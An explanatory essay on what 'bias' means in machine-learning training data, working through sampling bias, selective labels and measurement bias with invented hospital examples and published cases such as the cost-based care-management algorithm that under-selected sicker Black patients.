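# Bias in Training Data as a Technical and a Moral Notion

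## How data teach a model, and why "bias" has several meanings

Machine learning is a way of building software from recorded cases, called training data. To predict who will repay a loan or who has a disease, engineers give a program many past cases instead of writing out rules, and the program searches for patterns that connect the facts of each case with its outcome. The search produces a model, which makes predictions about new people. Hospitals, banks, employers and courts use such models, and so do the makers of chatbots and translation services. Since a model takes its patterns from the training data, complaints about unfair predictions often turn into complaints about the data.

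The usual complaint that data are "biased" can mean that the data leave some people out, that they record some groups wrongly, or that they correctly record a world in which some groups are worse off than others. Two people can therefore agree that a dataset is biased and still disagree about what went wrong and what to change. The word is confusing partly because statisticians and engineers already used it in technical senses before anyone worried about unfair software.

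### From examples to predictions

Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, a survey of the word's many uses, describe the standard set-up with a bank that wants help in deciding on loan applications. For each past applicant the bank has a row of features, such as income, property, family status and credit history. Beside the row stands a label, the recorded answer that the model should learn to predict, here 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". The training data are then $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, with $x_i$ for the features of applicant $i$ and $y_i$ for the label. Learning means finding a function $f$ whose output $f(x_i)$ comes close to $y_i$. The most common measure of closeness is the sum of squared errors:

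$$L(f)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(x_i)-y_i\right)^2$$

If the label is 1 and the model's output is 0.9, that applicant adds 0.01 to the sum; an output of 0.2 adds 0.64. Training means searching for the function with the smallest sum. In practice, a set of numerical weights defines the function, and a computer adjusts the weights until the sum stops falling. Language models learn on the same principle, with a different measure of error. Their label is the next word of a text, so nobody has to write labels by hand.

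Nothing in this procedure checks whether a label is true or whether anybody ought to act on a pattern. If the bank's labels are its loan officers' past decisions, the model learns to predict those decisions. Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, write that practically all learning algorithms produce models that partly "mirror" the statistics of the historical data. In their example, a university trains a model on former students to predict "student success". Somebody first has to define success, which could mean grades, salary after graduation or the respect of fellow students, and the model will fit whichever of these is used as the label.

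### Populations, rates and proxies

The target population is the people on whom the model will be used, which is rarely everybody. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that a lender's target population is the people who apply for loans, and that for a tool that helps judges decide on release before trial, it is the people the police have arrested. Earlier choices shaped both populations, because a creditor decided whom to send an offer and an officer decided whom to arrest. A fairness check limited to applicants can therefore miss unfairness in how people came to apply.

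A base rate is the share of a group that has a given outcome. If 30 of a town's 200 borrowers default, their base rate of default is 15 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that base rates often differ between social groups for outcomes that institutions want to predict, such as reoffending, loan repayment and success on the job. Whether a recorded difference is accurate and, if so, what caused it are separate questions that are easily confused.

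"Disparity" is a neutral term for any difference between groups, whether in base rates, predictions or errors. A model that predicts a higher risk of heart disease for older people produces a disparity between age groups, and few would object to it.

What an institution wants to know is often hard to record, so it uses a proxy that is easier to record. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a law school that wants students with an aptitude for legal material but can't observe that aptitude until they arrive, so it looks at admissions test scores. Arrests are a similar proxy for crimes, although an arrest depends on the actions of the police as well as those of the suspect.

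Writers on fairness also use "proxy" to mean a feature that reveals a person's group. Neighbourhoods in US cities correlate strongly with race, so deleting race from the data doesn't stop a model from treating people differently along racial lines. *Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues, 2020) also calls such features "redundant encodings", a name that distinguishes them from the other kind of proxy. In its hypothetical car insurance example, members of a minority and aggressive drivers both like red cars. An insurer that charges more for red cars will then charge the minority more, even if no one has recorded who belongs to it.

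A model that predicts risk as a percentage is calibrated if its predictions match the actual rates in every group. For example, if it gives some people a 20 percent risk, 20 percent of those people in each group turn out to have the outcome. Calibration describes predictions across many people, so a calibrated model can still be wrong about any one of them.

### What different people call bias

The word "bias" first meant a slant. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, trace it from Greek through the Old French *biais*, which people applied to cutting cloth on the diagonal. It came into English through the game of bowls, where it meant the uneven weighting that makes a ball curve as it rolls and carried no moral blame.

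In statistics, bias belongs to an estimator, which is a rule for calculating a guess about an unknown quantity from data. *How to Shift Bias*, a paper on learning and evolution, defines it as the difference between the estimator's average value and the thing it estimates. In symbols, if $\theta$ is the true value and $\hat\theta$ the guess,

$$\text{bias}(\hat\theta)=E[\hat\theta]-\theta,$$

where $E$ stands for the average over many repetitions. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy has a bias of two kilos, however faithfully it repeats itself. A cheap scale whose errors spread evenly over five kilos to either side has a bias of zero, even though most of its single readings are worse. Estimator bias needs a true value for comparison and implies no wrongdoing. Strictly speaking it isn't a property of data at all, as Mitchell and colleagues remark in a footnote. "Biased data",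 to a statistician, is shorthand for data from which the usual calculations will miss the truth on average.

Machine learning also has an older meaning of "bias", now called inductive bias. Infinitely many functions fit any finite dataset. One is a lookup table that returns the stored answer for every past applicant and "refuse" for everybody else. Its squared error on the training data is zero (provided no two identical applicants got different answers), but it is useless for new applicants. To generalise to new people, a learner has to prefer some functions to others, such as straight lines to wiggly ones, though an engineer can replace one preference with a better one. In 1980 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this preference "bias" in a paper arguing that it was necessary, as Hellström and colleagues recount. A model with too little inductive bias fits the noise in its data,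 and one with too much fits neither the old cases nor the new ones.

The two technical uses interact, which makes the shared name even more confusing. According to *How to Shift Bias*, the strongest possible inductive bias minimizes estimator bias if it is correct and maximizes estimator bias if it is incorrect. For example, if income and repayment are related by a straight line, a learner restricted to straight lines will find the relation quickly and get it right on average. If the relation is curved, the same learner will keep missing it however much data it gets. Hellström and colleagues apply this to fairness. When engineers require a model to make errors equally often in two groups, they exclude every function that breaks the requirement, so they increase the inductive bias to reduce the kind of bias newspapers write about.

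Calling something biased in that last way is a reproach. It accuses a judge, for example, of prejudging a case, and a difference in treatment alone doesn't justify that accusation. A bank's decision system is meant to treat applicants differently, approving some and refusing others. Hellström and colleagues observe that refusing people for a very low income and refusing them for their ethnicity are technically the same operation, yet many people accept the first and condemn the second. Engineers even use "discrimination" as a term of praise for a model's ability to tell cases apart.

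Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum applied "bias" as a reproach to computer systems in 1996, and Ghosh and Wilson credit them with the first explicit treatment of the subject. They defined biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups" in favour of others. This definition excludes faults that affect people at random and regular differences in treatment that are fair. A finding of bias therefore requires a prior judgement about what is unfair. Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions, practices and attitudes, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias appears only when people use a system.

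Later definitions went in other directions. Smith (2023), in *Operationalising AI bias standards*, presents the vocabulary of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which define bias as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups. This definition no longer requires unfairness, and the standards use "unwanted bias" for the objectionable kind. A clinic that offers flu vaccine to the elderly first is biased in this neutral sense. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, an encyclopedia entry, defines bias more broadly to include outcomes that are "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate". A model can therefore count as biased because it is wrong, because it is unjust, or merely because its results differ between groups. Fazelpour and Danks start from systematic deviation relative to some standard, which they leave the speaker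 to name.

Most researchers don't say which meaning of bias they are using. Ghosh and Wilson reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems, published over ten years in four leading venues, and found that 155 of them (82 percent) gave no working definition. These papers typically stated that biases and stereotypes exist and can do harm, then gave a mathematical measure. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, used software to sort 6,520 articles by topic and found widely differing conceptions of bias, with some researchers treating it as a statistical parameter to tune. They had searched for the word itself, so some of that variation probably comes from researchers using the same word for unrelated subjects. This is less likely to explain the 82 percent, because Ghosh and Wilson had already excluded papers on purely technical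 biases, such as a model's sensitivity to the position of an item in a list.

### Two groups and one disease

The following invented example keeps the facts fixed while the meaning of "bias" changes. Two groups, A and B, have 1,000 members each, and some members of both groups have the same disease.

| Group | People | With the disease | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| B | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

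These are the true figures, and the cause of the difference is known. Past discrimination confined B's members to damp housing, which causes their higher rate.

Suppose a hospital wants to decide whom to call in for a test. It trains a model on a complete and correct record of all 2,000 people, who are also its target population. The label is 1 for a person with the disease and 0 for a person without it, and the only feature is the person's group. If the model had to give everyone the same risk, the best figure would be 15 percent, with a total squared error of 255. If it can give each group a separate figure, a risk of 10 percent for A gives an error of $100(0.9)^2+900(0.1)^2=90$, and a risk of 20 percent for B gives $200(0.8)^2+800(0.2)^2=160$, for a total of 250. No other pair of figures gives a smaller total, so the trained model assigns 10 percent to A and 20 percent to B.

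Those figures are calibrated, while a flat 15 percent would be too high for A and too low for B. Deleting the group column might change little if the hospital's files also held addresses, because the model could recover much of the difference from where people live.

So the model has learned that a member of B is at twice the risk of a member of A. Is it biased?

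## Sampling bias: who is missing from the data

The hospital in the example had a record of everybody in both groups, which real hospitals almost never have. Suppose it trains the model on the files of a local clinic instead. Members of A go there for check-ups whether or not they feel ill. Many members of B can't easily get there and tend to come only after they have symptoms.

| Group | People seen | Of these, with the disease | Rate in the files | True base rate |
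|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 of 1,000 | 90 | 10% | 10% |
| B | 300 of 1,000 | 120 | 40% | 20% |

Every entry in the files is correct, but a model trained on them will still give B a risk of 40 percent, double the true figure. Its squared error over all 2,000 people is 90 for A and $200(0.6)^2+800(0.4)^2=200$ for B, a total of 290. Predicting 15 percent for everybody gave a total of 255, so the hospital would do better to ignore the groups than to estimate each group's risk from the clinic's files.

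This is sampling bias, a systematic mismatch between the people in the data and the people in the target population. If $S=1$ means that a person entered the data, $x$ stands for the features and $y$ for the label, there is sampling bias when

$$P(x,y\mid S=1)\neq P(x,y),$$

with the right-hand side describing the target population. In group B, 60 percent of the ill entered the files (120 of 200) but only 22.5 percent of the healthy (180 of 800), and that difference does all the damage. B also makes up a quarter of the files when it should make up half, but this alone would be harmless here. A random 300 members of B would include about 60 ill people, and the model would learn the correct 20 percent. The definition of "sample bias" in *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) fits the clinic well, because it covers sampling that varies with both group and outcome.

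Engineers usually test a model on data held back from training, but that test won't catch the error. The held-back files would also show 40 percent for B, so the model would look calibrated.

### How people go missing

Some people never enter the records, which *Big Data in Context* calls "data absenteeism". It cites a study of 51 US biobanks, which store samples and health data for research. Hispanic and Latino people were 18 percent of the census population but 7 percent of those enrolled in selected biobanks. Other people have incomplete records. PREVENT, a calculator of cardiovascular risk, requires cholesterol values, and *The coverage gap in PREVENT* reports that in one group of US states, 72.6 percent of uninsured low-income adults got the cholesterol checks they needed, compared with 93.7 percent of the insured. A developer who keeps only complete files will therefore tend to exclude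 the uninsured. Sparse records also make predictions less accurate for people who remain in the data. *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024) reports that a model identified 57 to 58 percent of new diabetes cases among people with delayed or unaffordable care and 66 percent among the rest.

Hospital records also overrepresent sick people, which distorts the relations between illnesses as well as their rates. Conderino, Anthopolos and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data*, compared the records of 454,612 young adults in New York with a national telephone survey. In the hospital records, the odds of diabetes were 3.01 times as high for people with asthma as for people without it, compared with 1.23 times in the survey. Patients with diabetes had about 45 recorded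 encounters each and the others about 14, so doctors had many more chances to record a second illness. Two kinds of statistical adjustment reduced the hospital figure to 1.79 and 1.42. But the differences in diabetes between racial groups roughly matched the surveys without any adjustment, so one distorted pattern doesn't show that the rest are distorted too. Conderino and colleagues treat the problem mainly as one of errors in the records, such as missed diagnoses, but note that it can also count as a selection problem.

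The direction of the error depends on how people entered the dataset. According to *Artificial intelligence for predicting and preventing adverse pregnancy outcomes*, healthier women attend more routine antenatal visits, while specialist hospitals receive a disproportionate number of severe cases. The same condition can therefore look too rare in data from routine visits and too common in data from specialist hospitals.

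A subtler gap arises when an institution has everybody's features but learns the outcome only for people it treated in a certain way. This is the problem of selective labels, a term that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues on bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but stay hidden from outcomes that never exist. A refused applicant who borrows from another bank repays or defaults without the first bank observing it, whereas one who gets no loan anywhere does neither. The first bank can still compare how many applicants it approves from each group, but it can't observe how many of those it refused would have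 repaid.

Retraining can make this worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a toy case in which everyone a model accepts turns out well. When the model is retrained on only those people, it moves to the most extreme setting available, because its data never include a failure that would correct it.

In medicine, a missing outcome may be unknowable. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, because doctors withdrew life support or another fatal event came first. Of the other 1,068 patients, 726 (68 percent) recovered. Based on outcomes alone, the recovery rate for all patients with continued treatment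 could be anywhere from 29 percent, if none of the 1,429 would have recovered, to 86 percent, if all of them would have.

Counting those 1,429 deaths as failed recoveries trains a model to predict when doctors tend to give up, while leaving them out makes its predictions too optimistic. Shen and colleagues used experts' estimates of those patients' chances of recovery from an earlier clinical study. A neural network trained only on known outcomes differed from those estimates by 41 percentage points on average. Training it to agree with the experts cut the gap to 5 points, and it still ranked the patients with known outcomes equally well. But its average squared error on those patients rose from 0.116 to 0.407, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by guessing 50 percent for everyone. The experts' estimates were also guesses, so agreeing with them does not prove that the model is accurate.

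Finally, a group may be present but small. In a random sample of 20 members of B, one expects 4 to be ill, but in about one sample in six the illness rate will be below 10 percent or above 30 percent. Such errors average out over many samples, so a statistician would call them noise. They can also occur in a representative sample if the group is a small share of the population.

Having few members of a group in the training data matters less in practice than people often assume, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025). Ceccon and colleagues removed growing shares of a disadvantaged group from the training data of seven datasets, up to the whole group, and tested the models on data that still included it. Their main measure was the equal-opportunity gap, the difference between groups in the share of truly positive cases that a model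 identifies. The gap mostly changed little. The clearest exceptions were women in an income dataset, where it grew from 0.08 to 0.21, and women in a set of chest X-rays, where it grew from 0.01 to 0.06. The likely explanation is that the features often predict the outcome in much the same way in both groups, so what a model learns from one group also works for the other. This can't happen in the hospital example, where the only feature is the group. Ceccon and colleagues also removed people at random, so their result is little evidence about a clinic that sees mainly ill people.

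### What reweighting and more data can repair

The easiest fix is to reweight the data, counting some records more heavily to make up for people who are missing. The hospital might restore B to its proper size by counting each of B's files $1000/300\approx3.33$ times, but that gives 400 ill people and 600 healthy ones, so the rate is still 40 percent. Correcting the rate takes weights of $200/120\approx1.67$ for the ill and $800/180\approx4.44$ for the healthy, which the hospital can calculate only if it already knows the base rate.

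Reweighting helps when recorded features explain who appears in the data. Suppose members of B went to the clinic because of a cough, and coughers with the disease were no more likely to go than coughers without it. The hospital could then survey the town for coughs and weight its records to match. More generally, among people with the same recorded features, the chance of appearing in the data must not depend on the outcome, and it must not be zero. Mitchell and colleagues point out that judges may never have released any defendants with certain features, which leaves no records to weight. A developer can extrapolate from other defendants or assume that everyone with those features would have offended. Mitchell and colleagues think such assumptions are unlikely to hold.

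Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, treat the case where outcomes are selective and the model also moves to a new hospital. The expected error there is an average over patients at the old hospital,

$$E\left[\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\cdot\frac{D}{\pi(x)}\cdot\ell\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the model's error on a patient, $D$ is 1 if the outcome is on record and 0 otherwise, and $\pi(x)$ is the chance of that for patients with features $x$. If such patients are twice as common at the new hospital and only half of them got the relevant test, each one on record counts four times. In trials on US intensive-care records with simulated outcomes, a refined version of this formula had the least bias at the hospitals that differed from the original one, and correcting for only one of the two faults often misled. But when Ulichney and Coston let an unrecorded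 factor influence both who got tested and who was ill, every method they tried became biased. The data can't directly show whether such a factor is at work.

A developer who can't correct the bias may still be able to limit how bad it could be. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, assume that the developer has full information on a few causes of selection in the target population, such as age or income, and only averages and spreads for the other variables. Their bound is

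$$\text{error in the target population}\;\le\;E_{\text{data}}\left[w\cdot\phi\cdot\ell\right].$$

The weight $w$ corrects for the causes of selection with full information. The factor $\phi$ covers the remaining causes by assuming, for each record, the least favourable value they could take. The team simulated biased samples from 255,612 participants in All of Us, a US health research programme, and the bound held in 97 percent of prediction tasks, against 82 percent for the next-best method. They had chosen tasks in which the model got noticeably worse outside its sample, since that is where a warning matters. With real selection, from one Boston hospital to All of Us, the bound came close to the actual error for high blood pressure and diabetes. It wouldn't solve the problem at the clinic as described, because Liu and colleagues also assume that selection is independent of the outcome once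 the causes of selection are fixed, and at the clinic the disease itself brings people in.

The other standard advice is to get more data. Ten clinics like this one would yield 3,000 members of B, of whom 1,200 would be ill, and the model would make the same error with more confidence. Data from elsewhere have their own mismatches. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested the effect of adding data using intensive-care records from 12 hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 records from one hospital, added 1,000 from another (or from the same one), and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group at the first hospital. For Black patients, the best source raised accuracy by 4.2 percent on average and the median source raised it by 0.6 percent, while the worst lowered it by 4.1 percent. At one hospital, every addition improved accuracy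 for patients overall, but nearly all of them reduced it for patients whose race was recorded as "Other".

Three obvious criteria for choosing a source did not reliably predict an improvement: the number of patients from the group, their share, and their similarity to the target patients. Some of the swings are probably noise, because 400 test records from the hospital with the smallest share of Black patients would include about six from Black patients. Accuracy did track the gap between the share of a group that the model labels positive and the share that is actually positive. Part of this is arithmetic, because a model that labels 40 percent of a group ill when 20 percent are ill must be wrong about at least 20 percent of the group. A hospital can use the gap as a guide only if it has true outcomes for the group it is trying to serve.

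Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models after training and report that combining recalibration with well-chosen data generally works best. Their averages support this for White patients, but for Black patients recalibration lowered the best result from 4.2 to 3.4 percent and increased the worst loss from 4.1 to 5.9 percent.

So more data reliably reduce noise if they come from the right people and are labeled correctly. If many of a group's labels are wrong, adding its members can do harm, as Ceccon and colleagues found. Correcting selection bias requires collecting data on the people who are missing. If the hospital tested a random 100 of the 700 members of B whom the clinic never saw, it would find about 11 ill. Combining the illness rates of 40 percent among the 300 the clinic saw and 11.4 percent among the other 700 gives the true rate of 20 percent. A bank could similarly lend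 to a few randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, though some of those loans would go bad. But it would be unethical to assign life support by lottery to fill in a dataset. For HIV records in the southern United States, *The Lifecycle of Electronic Health Record Data in HIV-Related Big Data Studies* suggests making care cheaper and easier to reach, which would improve the data by improving the situation they describe.

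### Representative of whom?

Sampling bias is not purely technical, because a sample is unrepresentative only relative to a population that somebody chooses. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, imagine a self-driving car meant for the whole United States but trained only on data from Pittsburgh. It may learn local driving customs that don't apply elsewhere. The same data might show no bias when measured against driving in Pittsburgh. If somebody ships the car to Britain, where people drive on the left, Danks and London blame the use of the car outside its intended setting. If the maker had intended it for the whole world, they would blame the training data, even though the recordings would be identical.

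The choice of which population the data should represent need not be a moral one. It depends on what the model is for, whether or not that purpose is good. A company that sells cars only in Pittsburgh has made a business decision, and one that sells them nationwide has a reason to want national data even if it cares only about sales. A burglar who trains a model on the habits of one suburb and uses it in another also has a sampling problem, but nobody thinks he owes the second suburb a better sample.

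But an institution can change its purpose to fit the data. If the hospital declares that its target population is the people who visit the clinic, 40 percent becomes the right figure for B, and the sampling bias disappears without any new records. That is the correct population for deciding how many test kits the clinic should stock. Suppose instead that the hospital decides to invite only people already on file because the others are expensive to reach. Its data now match its purpose, but it no longer considers 80 ill members of B and 10 of A. Someone could object that the hospital ought to serve those people, but that is a moral or perhaps legal claim, not a statistical one.

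People must make a similar judgement about how closely a sample should match its population, since no sample matches in every respect. Liu and colleagues treat All of Us as nationally representative, while Zink and colleagues describe it as a convenience sample that doesn't represent US patients. All of Us may be good enough for testing a model from a single Boston hospital but not for estimating how common a disease is. Which differences affect the predictions is a factual question, but how much error is tolerable, and for which group, depends partly on how much the errors harm the people concerned. People who disagree about what the hospital owes the absent members of B can still agree on how much the clinic's files overstate B's risk in the town.

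## Measurement bias: when the record is wrong for some groups

Suppose the hospital solves its sampling problem and obtains a file on all 2,000 people. It still doesn't know who is ill, because the files record diagnoses, and a doctor makes a diagnosis only after ordering the right test and recognising the result. Doctors have diagnosed 90 of the 100 ill people in A, but only 90 of the 200 in B, where appointments are harder to get.

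| Group | People | With the disease | Diagnosed | Rate in the files | True base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 9% | 10% |
| B | 1,000 | 200 | 90 | 9% | 20% |

A model trained on these files gives everybody a risk of 9 percent, which is slightly too low for A and less than half the true figure for B. Somebody who searched the files for a disparity would find none, and the model's predictions match the records for both groups. The bias doesn't show because B's lower rate of diagnosis happens to cancel out its higher rate of illness, which makes the recorded rates equal.

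Testing on the same files would also lead the hospital to choose the 9 percent model over one that predicts the true risks of 10 and 20 percent. The 9 percent model has a lower total squared error when measured against the recorded labels (163.8 compared with 176), but a higher one when measured against who is really ill (262.2 compared with 250).

### Errors that differ by group

This is measurement bias, a systematic error in what is recorded that is larger for some groups or different in kind. If $y$ is the true value, $\tilde y$ the recorded one and $g$ the group, there is measurement bias when

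$$P(\tilde y\mid y,\,g=A)\neq P(\tilde y\mid y,\,g=B).$$

In the example, an ill person has a 90 percent chance of a diagnosis in A and a 45 percent chance in B. If no healthy person gets a diagnosis, the recorded rate is the base rate times that chance, which is 9 percent in both groups ($0.10\times0.90=0.20\times0.45=0.09$). If doctors had missed half of the ill in both groups, the recorded rates would be 5 percent in A and 10 percent in B. Those rates would also be wrong, but a hospital with few test kits would still know to start with B.

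Researchers usually call measurement bias in labels "label bias." It does more damage than random labeling mistakes, which tend to average out over many records.

An institution can also introduce the error by choosing the wrong thing to record. A diagnosis at least refers to the disease, but no instrument directly measures "academic success" or "need for care". Psychologists say a measure has construct validity if it captures the concept it is supposed to capture. Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues (2022) treat measurement bias as a threat to construct validity in *The worst of both worlds*, which compares how psychology and machine learning go wrong. The bias can arise because the data are coarser or poorer for some groups, or because somebody has reduced a complicated target to a few proxies that favour certain groups, in which case every entry in the dataset may be correct.

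### A score that predicted spending

The best-known example comes from US care-management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product, from a class of tools that by industry estimates scored about 200 million people a year. Outside researchers seldom see how commercial software works, but this team had the inputs, the label, the scores and the patients' later health.

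The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

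At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score, so differences in how doctors coded illnesses did not fully explain the gap.

The label was the explanation. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White ones. It spent less on surgery and specialists for Black patients, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues didn't establish why, but earlier research suggests two reasons. Poorer patients may lack transport, childcare or time off work even when they have insurance. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination by doctors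 or patients' mistrust of them. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when they were randomly assigned a Black doctor.

Black patients in the sample were much sicker than White patients, with 1.9 chronic illnesses on average against 1.2. The health system spent more on the average Black patient ($8,442 against $7,540), but the extra spending didn't keep pace with the extra illness. Black patients also had slightly higher scores, and they made up 17.7 percent of the people automatically identified for the programme but only about 12 percent of the sample. A check of demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that gets the favourable decision without adjusting for illness, would therefore have suggested that the software favoured Black patients.

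To measure the shortfall, the team simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the software was meant to predict, so 46.5 percent indicates the size of the gap and isn't a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

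The team trained three new models on the same kinds of features, again without race, and changed only the label. The table shows who ranked in each model's top 3 percent.

| Label | Black share of those selected | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic illnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
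| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected. The selected patients also accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own records. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with equal scores. When the two teams replaced the label with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

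### Accurate for cost, wrong for need

By one common test, the original score was fair. It was roughly calibrated for cost: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. If $R$ is the score, $C$ the following year's cost and $H$ the number of chronic illnesses,

$$E[C\mid R,\text{Black}]\approx E[C\mid R,\text{White}]\quad\text{but}\quad E[H\mid R,\text{Black}]>E[H\mid R,\text{White}].$$

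Both statements can be true because the same illness led to less spending on Black patients. For the same reason, a more accurate prediction of cost wouldn't have helped.

The spending records accurately showed what was paid. For an insurer setting next year's budget, cost is the right label and the score has little or no measurement bias. The bias appears when a hospital uses spending to measure need.

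In October 2019, New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, to show that the software wasn't discriminatory or stop using it. The company answered that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that the company also said the score was only one input to the decision, alongside the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The article quotes an industry analyst, Cynthia Burghard, who asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how one academic medical centre had used it.

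The manufacturer's own replication shows that the gap in health at equal scores wasn't limited to one hospital, though other hospitals may have relied on the score less. At the hospital in the study, doctors' knowledge of their patients had little effect on the share of enrolled patients who were Black. That share was 19.2 percent, compared with 18.3 percent if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores.

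The programme's purpose matters more to the dispute. Saving money was one of its aims, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost was a reasonable choice. But they add that such programmes increase spending on primary care and help at home, and save money mainly by preventing crises that end in very expensive treatment. So even a hospital that cared only about money had reason to prefer avoidable cost as its label, and with that label the Black share of those selected was 21 percent instead of 14. The company's defence works for a budget forecast but not for choosing patients, whether the hospital wants to treat the sickest people or to save money.

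Need is itself a proxy here. A hospital ideally wants to know who would benefit from the programme, and it assumes that the sickest patients would benefit most.

Later researchers have mostly accepted the finding and argued about its implications. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, reject many of the usual complaints about medical software, including that it selects unequal shares of each group, but they agree that cost was a poor proxy for need and diverted care from sicker Black patients. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) traces the cause further back, to longstanding racial inequities in access to health care and its quality. I see no conflict between the two accounts.

 

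A better label directs more of the programme's places to Black patients, while the unequal access that lowered spending on them remains.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for catching such a label before a developer uses it. On the same problem, it compares total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness as labels in a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, and reports that a sample of this size is enough to identify the least distorted label. The method can only choose among labels the hospital already has.

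If cost is the only label available, leaving out some of the features can help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital's data. They trained one model to predict cost from 150 features, and another to predict it from only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past spending and demographics. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the next year, and it selected more Black patients. The extra features improved the prediction of cost, partly by indicating who tends to get expensive care.

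### Arrests as a measure of crime

Courts that use arrests as a proxy for crime have the same problem. Suppose that 20 percent of the people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, and that the police catch half of the offenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The arrest rates will be 10 and 5 percent, even though the offence rates are equal. Measurement bias here creates a false difference, rather than hiding a real one as it did in the hospital example.

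Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study of Seattle in which concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did the same. Another study used mobile phone movements to estimate how much people speed, and found that the number of speeding tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after adjusting for differences in speeding.

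Suppose two defendants each have three past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. That defendant has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence was more likely to end in an arrest. If the neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, the same defendant is less likely to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will therefore give a higher risk score to the defendant who is less likely to reoffend.

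Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove a more general rule for models in which the feature enters linearly. Leaving out a feature improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike in the other features, it is positively correlated with the proxy and negatively with the true outcome, or the reverse. They applied the rule to records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a US county, simulating the actual offending because nobody had observed it. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions in simulations where people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and arrest record, but made them worse where people from those areas offended sufficiently more. Arrest records can't show which of these simulations is closer to the truth.

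### Diagnoses that never reach the record

A hospital that replaces cost with a count of illnesses still depends on diagnoses, which are also incomplete. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) measured conditions missing from medical records using UK Biobank, a large health study that tested the blood of everyone who joined, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Among the 186,449 participants they analysed, 19 percent of those with blood sugar in the diabetic range had no diagnosis or treatment on record. The same was true of 32 percent of those with poor kidney function and 62 percent of those with anaemia.

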